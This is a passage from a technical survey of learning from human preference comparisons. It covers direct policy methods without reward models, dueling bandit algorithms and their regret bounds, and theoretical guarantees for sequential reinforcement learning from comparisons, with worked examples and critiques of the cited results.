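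A policy learned from limited data may favor actions nobody has judged, even if the labelers are perfect. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, where labelers have compared only the first two and chosen each equally often. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits those answers perfectly, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which usually takes the third action. To address this, they multiply the rejected segment's total by a number λ below 1, usually 0.5. Making both segments less probable then raises the loss, so training favors the first policy.

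### Robot arms and human answers

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, they recorded 2,500 episodes from policies that succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time, then cut the episodes into 64-step segments. A program labeled pairs of segments by using an expert policy to estimate each segment's advantage. One dataset had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. The other had only 2,500 segments but included comparisons of every possible pair, over three million in total, which is too many for people to label.

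The main baseline fitted a reward model and then ran an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on it. With exact positions as input and 10,000 comparisons, contrastive preference learning beat all earlier methods on five of the six tasks, and comparing every pair improved it further. With camera images, it was about equal to the reward-model method given 10,000 comparisons, but with every comparison it won on four tasks and tied on one. It also did better than copying the best recorded episodes, so it wasn't merely imitating them. Training from images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for the reward-model method.

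They also used human answers on four collections of simulated walking and hopping, with 100 answers for each collection that included expert recordings and 500 for each of the others. A score of 100 is roughly an expert's:

| Recordings | Contrastive preference learning | Preference Transformer | Simpler reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert | 109.2 | 110.2 | 99.9 |
| Walker, from a learner's training | 48.3 | 76.6 | 71.6 |
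| Hopper, with expert | 109.1 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, from a learner's training | 72.4 | 78.9 | 60.2 |

The direct method averages 85, while the two reward-model methods average 88 and 80. Its one bad result is on the second dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that those answers don't fit the advantage-based model because a single person gave them, following rules planned in advance. That explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, it confirms that the method depends heavily on how people answer.

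### Estimating a gradient from a panel

Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, took a different approach that works with random transitions and has no implicit reward. A *zeroth-order* method finds the uphill direction on a surface by comparing heights at nearby points, without a formula for the slope. Here the surface is the policy's expected return, and people compare the heights. Each update has five steps:

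1. The learner draws a random direction v in the space of the policy's d parameters and creates a second policy by moving a distance μ in that direction.
2. It runs both policies to produce N pairs of trajectories.
3. M people compare the trajectories in each pair, and the learner records the share p who prefer the one from the changed policy.
4. It applies the inverse of the link function to each share and averages the results. This estimates how much higher the changed policy's expected return is.
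5. It multiplies this estimate by d/μ and the learning rate, and moves the policy by that amount along v. A negative estimate moves it the other way.

For the Bradley–Terry model, the inverse link is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer the changed policy's trajectory in one pair and 45 of 100 prefer it in another. The estimated differences in return are 0.99 and −0.20, which average 0.40. With ten parameters (d = 10), a distance of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, the policy moves 0.08 along the random direction v. The update is multiplied by d because a random direction captures only a small part of the true slope.

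The algorithm needs a panel because a single answer gives a share of 0 or 1, where the inverse link is infinite. The algorithm trims extreme shares, but a small panel still biases the estimate, and dividing by μ magnifies that bias, so μ can't be very small.

Zhang and Ying assume that the link function is known, increasing and not too flat, and that the expected return changes smoothly with the policy's parameters. The return needn't be a sum of rewards per step, but everyone on the panel must judge by the same one. If the panel is large enough relative to the square of the episode length H, the expected squared slope at a randomly chosen update out of T is at most a constant times

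$$dH\cdot\frac{1}{T} \;+\; d^2\Big(\frac{\log M}{M}\Big)^{1/2} \;+\; dH\Big(\frac{d}{N}\Big)^{1/2}$$

The terms come from the limited number of updates, panel members and trajectory pairs. A small slope means only that small changes to the policy would barely improve it, and the policy may still be far worse than the best one. Reducing the squared slope to ε takes at most on the order of d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers in total, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Doubling d, the number of policy parameters, multiplies this bound by 256. An easy problem may need far fewer answers, but the bound is of no use for planning a study with people.

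The experiment was on a grid of 25 squares, where each move went in the opposite direction with a probability of 0.4. A thousand simulated people judged each of a thousand pairs between updates. That is a million answers per update, about 180 times what Christiano and colleagues collected for an entire Atari game. Some labelers followed the Bradley–Terry model, and others followed a lopsided Weibull model in which the order of presentation matters:

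| Method | Return, Bradley–Terry labelers | Return, Weibull labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Variant that changes a few parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Direct preference optimization with new data | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Each figure has a margin of 0.09, which seems to come from repeated evaluation, not repeated training, so the lead over the reward model is modest. Zhang and Ying attribute the very poor result in the last row to the random transitions and a weak reference policy. The reference policy and old data seem to have mattered more, because the version in the row above uses the same faulty formula and does almost as well as the reward model.

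### Mixing rewards and preferences

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Dual-Feedback Actor, which can learn from comparisons, numeric rewards or both. Its loss models the probability that a labeler prefers action a to action b as the logistic function of α(log π(a) − log π(b)). For whole trajectories, this loss is the same as the basic loss of contrastive preference learning, so the method still has an implicit reward.

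If labelers compare single actions and follow a Bradley–Terry model of the actions' long-run values with consistency β, this loss provably converges to the policy that Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for numeric rewards, would find with a randomness bonus of α/β. The proof also assumes that the policy stores a separate probability for every action and that labelers see every pair of actions equally often.

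When rewards are available, the program makes its own comparisons. It takes a stored state, the action the robot took there, and the action it took in the most similar stored state. A network trained on the rewards estimates both actions' long-run values, and the action with the higher estimate counts as preferred. Over five runs on each of six simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat SAC and learned more steadily. On one task, driving a car out of a valley, the researchers couldn't get SAC to learn at all. Because the comparisons depended on a network trained on numeric rewards, the experiment supports using comparisons to update a policy, but it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that numeric rewards can be dropped without losing performance.

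The second test of the Dual-Feedback Actor used only comparisons, on the same kind of grid as Zhang and Ying's. It learned faster than a reward model followed by PPO, even when the reward model had twice as much data, and came close to PPO with the true reward. But each label was the majority vote of 500 simulated people, which removes most of the noise. When two trajectories differ in return by 0.2, one simulated person picks the better one 55% of the time, and a majority of 500 does so about 99% of the time.

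Khorasani and colleagues also tried to reproduce the zeroth-order method. Its code wasn't available, so they reimplemented it from the paper but couldn't tune it to perform as well as their own method. A failed reproduction by the developers of a competing method isn't decisive, but no independent result yet confirms that the zeroth-order method beats a reward model.

### Learning before anyone answers

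Three methods from 2026 need fewer preference labels because they learn from something else first. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts with unlabeled recordings. One network turns each step into a vector of features, and another predicts which features the robot will encounter later if it takes a given action. The policy also receives a vector z, which specifies how desirable each feature is, and learns to act well for many values of z.

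The method then needs comparisons only to choose z. It averages the features over each segment and looks for the z whose product with these averages best predicts the labeler's choices. The earlier two-weight reward model did the same with distance and stumbles, except that a person had chosen those features. z is easy to find because it has at most a few hundred numbers and, with the networks fixed, every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. A second stage adjusts the networks as well, since they were not trained for this task.

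This approach has no separate reward network, but the product of z and a step's features is a reward, and the derivation explicitly assumes a reward of that form. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that it avoids learning a reward model. They report better results than earlier offline methods on simulated walking, navigation and manipulation, with fewer labels and with noisy answers.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses comparisons from old tasks so that a new task needs none of its own. It has an explicit reward model and is included here only because it addresses the same shortage of labels. The method converts trajectories from different tasks, and even different robots, into vectors of the same length and represents each comparison as the difference between two vectors. On the new task, it matches pairs of the robot's trajectories to similar labeled pairs from the old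 tasks and copies their labels, giving less weight to doubtful matches. It keeps updating the reward model with these labels while the robot learns.

On two sets of manipulation tasks and one set of locomotion tasks, Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or beat methods that used human labels for the new task. The method relies on people wanting similar things across tasks, such as efficient motion and a stable grip. Without labels for the new task, it cannot learn preferences specific to that task.

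The policy in Dong, He and colleagues' *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained on many related tasks. For a new task, it receives a few comparisons as part of its input and chooses actions based on them, without further training. The comparisons can be between actions at each step or between two whole trajectories.

The simplest version learns to predict the optimal action from the comparisons and the current state. It has no reward model, explicit or implicit, but someone must supply optimal actions for the training tasks, which is hard without knowing the rewards. Dong and colleagues therefore add training procedures that use only comparisons. On dueling bandits, navigation and robot control, they report results close to those of similar transformers trained with rewards. The approach moves most of the labeling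 to the training tasks, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of labels. It is worthwhile if the same policy is later used for many new tasks from the same family.

### Direct methods against reward models

The main practical advantage of a reward model is that it can score experience nobody has labeled. A reward model trained on a few hundred comparisons can assign a reward to every step of a large dataset. Contrastive preference learning, however, uses only the segments that labelers have compared. For the tests with human answers, Hejna and colleagues trained another model to predict which of two whole segments the person would choose, and used it to label the rest of the data. This model can't score a single step, so it isn't a reward function, but it can still be wrong about unfamiliar segments. The zeroth-order method wastes the most data, because it discards every trajectory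 and answer after one update.

The two approaches fail in different ways outside the data. Reinforcement learning tends to find behavior that the reward model overrates, like the reaching robot's spinning. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* makes the related argument for direct training that estimates of long-run value become too optimistic about situations the recordings barely cover. A direct method doesn't search for highly rated behavior, but its loss doesn't determine how the policy treats actions nobody compared. The policy also can't improve by trying things out unless someone keeps answering preference questions.

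Direct methods usually need less computation. Contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times as fast as the method it was compared with and used about a fifth of the parameters, though long segments take up a lot of memory. But skipping the reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. *PAWS* (2026) reports that DPPO, a direct method from 2023, succeeded in 9% to 17% of attempts on five of the same robot-arm tasks. By comparison, the policies that produced the data for one of those tasks, pressing a button, had success rates from 16% to 96%.

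A fair comparison would give both approaches the same answers, unlabeled recordings and tuning effort. The film-review experiment came close, but it involved text rather than a sequence of physical states. In the robot-arm experiments, the labels followed the choice model that contrastive preference learning assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that such labels should also help the reward-model method, because a fitted advantage is an especially easy reward to maximize. That is a reasonable defense, but they didn't repeat the experiments with a labeler who compares returns, the case where the direct method should do worst.

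The measure of success matters too. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the proposed method earned the highest return on the door-opening task but had a relatively low success rate, because the benchmark's handwritten reward could be exploited. On the four walking and hopping datasets, no method was consistently best when people labeled the comparisons. For now, a direct method makes most sense when there are many comparisons of good recordings and the labelers know the task well enough to recognize a good decision. When labels are scarce and the robot can keep gathering experience, a reward model makes better use of the labels and the new experience.

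## How many comparisons does it take to find the best option?

The comparisons a learner needs are easiest to count when there is a fixed list of options and no sequence of states. For example, finding the best of 16 finished walking controllers by comparing two at a time is a dueling bandit problem. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the standard version, in which every pair has its own fixed win probability and earlier outcomes don't affect later ones.

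The usual target is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats each of the others with probability above one half. The *gap* of any other option is the winner's chance of beating it, minus one half, so an option that loses to the winner 60% of the time has a gap of 0.1.

Someone who only wants the best controller cares about the total number of comparisons. Someone who runs a search engine and tests ranking methods on its users also cares about what those users see in the meantime, and regret is a measure of this. Most papers define the regret of one comparison as the average gap of the two options. *Strong regret* takes the larger gap and *weak regret* the smaller. If the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, the average regret is 0.2, the strong regret 0.3 and the weak regret 0.1. Weak regret is zero whenever the winner is one of the two options, which makes sense if the user can take the better one.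 Average and strong regret reach zero only when the learner compares the winner with itself. Such a comparison gives no information, so in practice the learner has stopped comparing options and committed to one.

### Telling two options apart

Hoeffding's inequality gives a basic count for one pair. After n comparisons, the chance that the observed share of wins is off by more than c is at most 2e^(−2nc²). Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

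$$n = \frac{\ln 40}{2c^2} \approx \frac{1.84}{c^2}$$

It takes about 185 comparisons to distinguish an option that wins 60% of the time (c = 0.1) from one that wins half the time. If the option wins only 51% of the time (c = 0.01), it takes about 18,400, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

These figures assume that the observed share equals the true one. An option that truly wins 60% of the time will fall short of 60% in about half of all samples, so a learner needs about 740 comparisons to make a clear result almost certain. Small gaps are also common. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) uses data on six ranking methods for an academic search engine, where the best method beat its rivals only 54% to 61% of the time.

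A learner that checks the results after every comparison needs a stricter test, because each check is another chance to be fooled. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) uses a test that stops when the observed share differs from one half by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2n(n+1)/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where δ is the allowed chance of error. At δ = 0.05 and an observed share of 60%, it stops after about 860 comparisons. The advantage is that it stops early when the gap is large, and nobody has to guess the gap beforehand.

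The paper uses this test to run a knockout tournament. Sixteen options take 15 matches, while testing every pair would take 120. A Condorcet winner wins the tournament as long as the test correctly decides the four matches it plays in, even if the test makes mistakes in other matches. However, two equally good options that are not the best can delay the tournament indefinitely, since their match may never produce a clear result.

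### Optimism

Nobody needs to know which of two also-rans is better. *Relative upper confidence bound*, which Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, avoids most of this waste through *optimism*: it treats each uncertain option as if it were as good as the data plausibly allow. If w_ij is the number of times option i has beaten option j, and n_ij is the number of times the learner has compared them, the optimistic estimate of i's chance of winning in round t is

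$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

The constant α must exceed one half, and a pair that the learner has never compared gets a high value by default. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner lists every option whose optimistic chance is at least one half against all the others. It picks one of these at random as the champion. If the list is empty, it picks any option.
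2. It chooses as challenger the option with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion. The champion's chance against itself counts as exactly one half.
3. It compares the two and updates the counts.

Suppose α is 0.51 and the learner has made 1,000 comparisons, 100 of them between options A and B. The bonus for this pair is then 0.19. If A won 30 of the 100, its optimistic chance is 0.49 and it can't be champion. If it won 40, its optimistic chance is 0.59 and it remains a candidate. The bonus grows slowly while a pair isn't being compared. If A and B weren't compared again, their bonus would be 0.22 by round 10,000. With 30 wins, A would then have an optimistic chance of 0.52 and be a candidate again. This protects a good option that had bad luck early on.

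A champion faces itself only once the optimistic estimate of every rival's chance of beating it is no more than one half.

Zoghi and colleagues tested the method on sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods, using simulated clicks to decide each comparison. It had 5 to 10 times less regret than the best earlier method, which compared random pairs and dropped clear losers, and it reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. But the runs lasted up to 4.5 million comparisons, which a busy search engine can collect but is more than a person watching robot videos could make.

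### Double Thompson sampling

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replace much of the optimism with random draws from the learner's current beliefs, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. For each pair, those beliefs are a Beta distribution, a curve over possible win probabilities that narrows as wins and losses accumulate. A round works as follows:

1. Using optimistic estimates, the learner counts how many rivals each option might beat, and keeps only the options with the highest count.
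2. It draws a win probability for every pair. Among the options it kept, it picks the one that beats the most rivals according to these draws.
3. It makes fresh draws for that option's pairs and picks the rival with the highest drawn chance of beating it. It skips rivals that have already clearly shown they are better, since comparing them again would teach it little. The option itself is also eligible, with a chance of one half.
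4. It compares the two and updates the counts.

A learner that relies only on random draws can get stuck on the wrong option. Wu and Liu give an example in which option 1 beats every rival 50.1% of the time, while option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 but beats all the others every time. In most draws, option 2 beats more rivals, so the learner would keep choosing it. The first step eventually prevents this, because once enough comparisons show that option 2 loses to option 1, option 2's highest possible count falls by one and the learner drops it. In Wu and Liu's experiments, this method had lower regret than earlier ones.

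### The fewest comparisons possible

Komiyama and colleagues proved how much any sensible algorithm must pay. By sensible they mean that its regret grows more slowly than every power of T, the number of rounds, on every problem with a Condorcet winner. For each option i other than the winner, such an algorithm must satisfy, for large T,

$$\sum_{j\ \text{beats}\ i} d(p_{ij})\, \mathbb{E}[n_{ij}] \;\ge\; \log T, \qquad d(p) = p\log 2p + (1-p)\log 2(1-p)$$

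Here p_ij is i's chance of beating j, and d(p), which is roughly 2(p − 1/2)², measures how easily one can distinguish a win rate of p from one half. The proof uses a second problem that is identical except that option i narrowly beats every other option. An algorithm that compares i too rarely can't distinguish the two problems, so it would do badly on the second.

The table shows what this means over a million rounds if the learner rules out an option by comparing it only with the winner:

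| Winner beats the option | Comparisons needed | Regret from those comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 690 | 34 |
| 55% of the time | 2,800 | 69 |
| 51% of the time | 69,000 | 345 |

The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, but the regret grows only with its inverse, because each choice of a nearly perfect option adds little regret. The bound grows only logarithmically with T. It is a sum over the options, so doubling the number of options, with similar gaps, about doubles the bound. If all pairs were compared equally often, doubling the number of options would increase the regret about fourfold.

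Several algorithms achieve this K log T growth, where K is the number of options. The original relative upper confidence bound algorithm guaranteed K² log T growth, and its inventors later improved this to K log T by changing how it picks the champion. Double Thompson sampling achieves K log T plus a K² log log T term. Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm matches the lower bound, including the constant. They also proved that knowing the options form a consistent ranking does not reduce long-run growth, because the constant stays the same.

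Comparing an option with another losing option can rule it out faster than comparing it with the best one. In one example, option 1 beats options 2, 3 and 4 only 60% of the time, but 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, each 90% of the time. Over a million rounds, ruling out option 3 takes about 690 comparisons with option 1 but only about 38 with option 2.

### When there is no Condorcet winner

There is no Condorcet winner if preferences among the best options are cyclic. This may be rare in practice. Zoghi and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from a set of 64 ranking methods, and at every size over 97% of the subsets had a Condorcet winner. Cycles among the other options were common, though, and a complete ranking without cycles became unlikely as the subsets grew.

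The *Copeland winner* is the option that beats the most others. At least one always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner. Finding a Copeland winner can take more comparisons, because a single defeat no longer rules an option out. Wu and Liu's general guarantee is that regret grows no faster than in proportion to K² log T, assuming no pair is exactly even. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that regret must grow at least in proportion to log T here too.

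The *Borda winner* is the option with the highest average chance of beating the others. It can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 80% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A beats each rival more than half the time, so it is the Condorcet winner, with an average win rate of 67.5%. But B's average is 70%, so B is the Borda winner. Any ordinary bandit method can find the Borda winner if the learner compares each option it tries with a random opponent and counts a win as a reward of 1.

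Zoghi and colleagues prefer the Condorcet winner because users choosing between it and the Borda winner would choose it. That argument is persuasive for picking one controller to keep. The Borda winner makes more sense when overall popularity matters, as Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, recommend. A von Neumann winner, a random mixture of options, always exists.

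### Options described by features

Testing 10,000 options individually is impractical. But if each option has d known features and its score is a weighted sum of them, the learner only has to estimate d weights, and every comparison provides information about every option.

A typical algorithm estimates the weights by logistic regression on the feature differences between compared options. Its confidence set is an ellipsoid of plausible weights around this estimate, whose shape is given by the design matrix V from experimental design. The learner then picks the option with the highest estimated score and compares it with the option that has the highest sum of estimated score and uncertainty about the score difference between the two.

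The regret, now measured in scores instead of win probabilities, grows as d√T, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the link function. The uncertainty about a difference x is roughly √d times √(xᵀV⁻¹x), the length of x as measured by V. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x, and the determinant can't grow faster than about Tᵈ, so the squared lengths add up to at most about d log T over all rounds. The lengths therefore add up to at most about √(dT log T), and multiplying by √d gives d√T.

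This bound doesn't depend on the number of options. Doubling the number of features doubles the bound, so keeping the same average regret takes four times as many comparisons. The bound grows with √T instead of log T because it covers every possible set of gaps, including gaps too small to detect in T rounds.

### Saturation

The factor for the link function can be very large. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 where two scores are equal but only 0.0066 where they differ by 5. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 increases the win probability from 50% to 73%, which is easy to detect. Raising the difference from 5 to 6 increases the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The curve has *saturated* there, so comparisons provide almost no information about the size of the difference.

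Older proofs assumed the smallest slope in every round, so their bounds include the factor κ from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' guarantee, which is one divided by that slope. If scores range from −B to B, κ is about e^(2B), or 150 when B = 2.5 and 22,000 when B = 5.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, show that a learner can mostly avoid the flat part of the curve. Their algorithm picks option a, the best according to the fitted reward function r₁. It then considers every reward function r that fits the past answers nearly as well, and chooses the opponent b and the function r together to maximize

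$$2r(b) - r_1(b) - 2r(a)$$

This favors an opponent with a high estimated score whose true score, relative to a, might be much higher than r₁ predicts. The proof uses a regret that counts both options. When that regret is small, both options are nearly the best, so their scores are close and the comparison falls on the steep part of the curve. Rounds with large errors can still fall on the flat part, but their number grows only logarithmically with T.

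For linear scores, the regret is at most on the order of

$$d\sqrt{BT} + d^2B^2\kappa^2$$

ignoring logarithms. The exponential factor no longer multiplies √T, but it hasn't disappeared. With five features and B = 2.5, the second term is about 3.5 million. If we also ignore constants, this bound is lower than an older one of κd√T only after about 20 million comparisons. The result is therefore more of a theoretical advance than a reason to expect savings in a study with people.

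For linear scores, a 2025 method had already moved the exponential factor out of the main term, which is dB^(3/2)√T. Zhang and colleagues extend this result to general classes of reward functions. Their guarantee requires that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the class contain the true reward function, and that two optimization problems be solved exactly in every round. Exact solutions are unrealistic with a neural network, and the researchers suggest approximations that their proof doesn't cover.

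### Continuous options

A walking controller with adjustable stride length and speed has infinitely many possible settings. In *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues (2026) assume only that nearby settings have similar scores. Specifically, the scores of two settings can differ by no more than the distance between the settings, a condition called *Lipschitz* continuity.

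Win rates from different regions aren't comparable if the opponents differ. A poor setting that beats a terrible one 80% of the time looks better than a good setting that beats an excellent one 40% of the time. The algorithm therefore compares every setting in a round with the same reference setting. It divides the space into cubes, samples settings from each, and discards a cube if its win rate against the reference is clearly too low. It splits the surviving cubes and repeats, then takes the next round's reference from the best cube.

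The regret grows as

$$T^{(d_z+1)/(d_z+2)}$$

apart from logarithms. The *zooming dimension* d_z describes how much of the space is nearly optimal: covering all settings within ε of the best takes about ε^(−d_z) balls of radius ε. If the score falls steadily in every direction from a sharp peak, d_z is 0 however many dials there are. If the peak is rounded, so that the score falls with the square of the distance, d_z is half the number of dials.

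Under this rate, halving the average regret takes 2^(d_z+2) times as many comparisons, which is 4 times as many for a sharp peak and 16 times as many for a rounded peak with four dials. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs about 3,100 just to assess a single cube with sides a quarter the length of the space. For a linear link function, Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Doing better with a few dozen comparisons therefore requires assuming more about the score than that it changes gradually.

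### Late answers

People often answer late or not at all. In *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let the learner wait up to M rounds for an answer, which arrives in time with a known probability q. Their method counts a missing answer as a defeat for the first option and compensates by weighting each win that arrives by 1/q. If 80% of answers arrive, each win counts as 1.25 wins.

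For linear scores, their regret bound is on the order of

$$\frac{M}{q}\,\kappa\, d\sqrt{T}$$

If only half the answers arrive, the regret bound doubles, and the learner needs four times as many queries to keep the same average regret. If answers can take up to ten rounds to arrive instead of one, the bound grows tenfold. This seems pessimistic, because a learner still waiting for ten answers has already received the earlier ones. The formula also simplifies √d + M to M, which is reasonable only if M is at least about √d.

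If delays are unrelated to the answers, a learner that knows which queries went unanswered could leave them out without introducing bias. The weighting is most useful when a missing answer looks like a "no", as when someone ignores an advertisement.

### Repeatable runs

Since these algorithms choose each pair based on earlier answers, a few chance results can lead two runs to compare different pairs. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026) address this in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*. They call an algorithm *ρ-replicable* if two runs with the same internal random numbers but fresh answers compare the same pairs in the same order with probability at least 1 − ρ.

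Their algorithms round the estimated win rates to a grid with a random offset that both runs share. Slightly different estimates then usually round to the same number and lead to the same decision. This requires more precise estimates, and therefore more comparisons. Let H be the sum of one divided by the gap, over all options except the best. The regret bounds, ignoring logarithms, are:

| Assumption about preferences | Regret bound |
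|---|---|
| Strong transitivity | K²H/ρ² |
| Relaxed transitivity, with a known constant γ | γ⁸K⁴H/ρ² |
| Linear scores | κd³√T/ρ |

*Strong transitivity* means that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. The relaxed version lets A's margin over C be up to γ times smaller. The first two bounds also assume that the options have a complete ranking and that A's margin over C is no larger than the other two margins combined. Without replicability, regret is roughly proportional to H. With five options and ρ = 0.2, the extra factor is 625 under strong transitivity and at least 15,625 under the relaxed version. Nobody knows whether even the factor of K² is necessary.

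In practice the penalty was smaller, because Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence widths instead of using those from the proofs. In one experiment, a language model judged six kinds of article summary over 30,000 rounds, with ρ set to 0.25. Pairs of runs agreed completely 79.5% of the time, compared with 29% without rounding and 0% with Beat-the-Mean, the older algorithm this work builds on.

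## What can be proved about learning sequential behavior from comparisons?

A learner could treat every policy as an option in a dueling bandit, but there are so many policies that a guarantee that grows in proportion to the number of options would be useless. On a grid of 25 squares with four moves and ten-step episodes, a deterministic policy picks a move for every square at every step, so there are 4^250, or about 10^150, possible policies.

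Proofs about sequential behavior use the fact that different policies pass through the same states. They also have to handle two difficulties that bandit problems don't have. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities at first, so it can't predict which trajectories a policy will produce. The labeler gives one answer for a whole trajectory, so the learner has to divide the credit among many steps. Learning the transition probabilities is usually easier, because the learner observes every transition without asking the labeler. Below, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode.

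### Dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee for this problem. Their method extends Thompson sampling to unknown transitions:

1. The learner keeps two probability distributions, one over the transition probabilities and one over the reward for each action in each state.
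2. It draws one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards. It then computes the best policy for that imagined world by value iteration, which works backward from the last step.
3. It makes fresh draws and computes a second policy in the same way.
4. It runs both policies, and the labeler picks the better trajectory.
5. It updates the transition distribution by counting where each action led, and the reward distribution by linear regression on the answers.

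The regression divides up the credit. It describes each trajectory by how often each action occurred in each state. Let x be the second trajectory's counts minus the first's, and let y be ½ if the labeler prefers the second trajectory and −½ otherwise. The estimated rewards are

$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where M is the design matrix again. Suppose λ is 1 and the labeler has answered one question. The preferred walk had two more steps on bare floor than the other, one fewer on carpet and one fewer on gravel. The estimates are then 0.14 for bare floor and −0.07 each for carpet and gravel, while any step that both walks took equally often stays at zero. As with the two-weight reward model, later comparisons have to sort out which of these differences mattered.

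The random draws also push the learner toward actions it has rarely tried, because their rewards are still uncertain.

The regret after T time steps grows at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

The proof relates the learner's regret to the information it gains about which policy is best. Identifying the best of A^(SH) policies takes at most SH log A units of information, or 347 for the grid with 10^150 policies. Novoseller and colleagues show that the squared regret of an episode is eventually at most SA/2 times the information gained from it. High regret therefore requires the learner to gain information quickly, which can't continue indefinitely because the total is limited.

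The guarantee is weak in other respects. It assumes a linear link function, meaning that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another rises linearly with the difference in their returns. It also holds only in the long run, partly because the proof relies on the transition model having converged. Even if it held from the start, with six states, two actions and 50-step episodes, the regret bound would be no lower than the worst possible regret until about 10,000 comparisons had been made.

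The experiments were more encouraging. With synthetic labelers on three small simulated tasks, the method clearly beat an earlier preference-based algorithm and nearly matched a version of posterior sampling that received the true reward at every step. One task has a small reward nearby and a larger one upstream. Most versions of the method did best on that task when the labels were slightly noisy, because almost perfect labels made it harder for the learner to abandon the small reward.

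### Judgments that aren't sums

A labeler may judge a robot's walk by its worst stumble rather than by a sum of per-step rewards. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, allow for this by describing each trajectory with d known features that can depend on the whole trajectory. The trajectory's score is a weighted sum of these features, and the labeler's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The best action can then depend on the past as well as the current state. For example, a robot that has already stumbled badly may be able to hurry with little risk of lowering its score further.

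If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate each policy's expected features. It estimates the weights by logistic regression and keeps every policy that no other policy clearly beats. It then runs the two of these policies whose expected features differ most in directions that past comparisons cover poorly. Ignoring logarithms and the sizes of the features and weights, the bound on regret over T rounds grows as κd√T and doesn't depend on the number of states. Here κ is again one divided by the smallest slope of the link function. With unknown transitions, the learner also favors policies that take rarely tried actions, and the bound gains terms that grow with S, A and H.

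The algorithm requires a lot of computation because it searches every policy that can depend on the past, and Pacchiano and colleagues describe the number of these as super-exponential. *Human-in-the-Loop* (2022), by Xiaoyu Chen and others, covers much more general models of transitions and preferences, but its algorithm is also computationally inefficient, even with a finite table of states, according to Wang, Liu and Jin's *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by assuming that rewards add up over steps, which lets a standard reinforcement learning algorithm find the policy.

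### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues asked whether preference-based learning needs its own algorithms at all. They built an interface that answers an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm's requests for rewards by comparing trajectories with a fixed reference:

1. The interface runs a random policy once and stores the trajectory as the reference. It also starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
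2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface checks how much better or worse than the reference each candidate rates it. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their values without asking anyone.
3. Otherwise, labelers compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The interface applies the inverse of the link function to the share of wins. If 88% of answers favor the new trajectory, for example, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a return 2 points above the reference's.
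4. The interface returns this number and discards the candidates that don't fit it.

Every reward is off by the reference's return, but this constant shift is harmless. The algorithm only has to tolerate small errors in the rewards, and most algorithms with guarantees do.

The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

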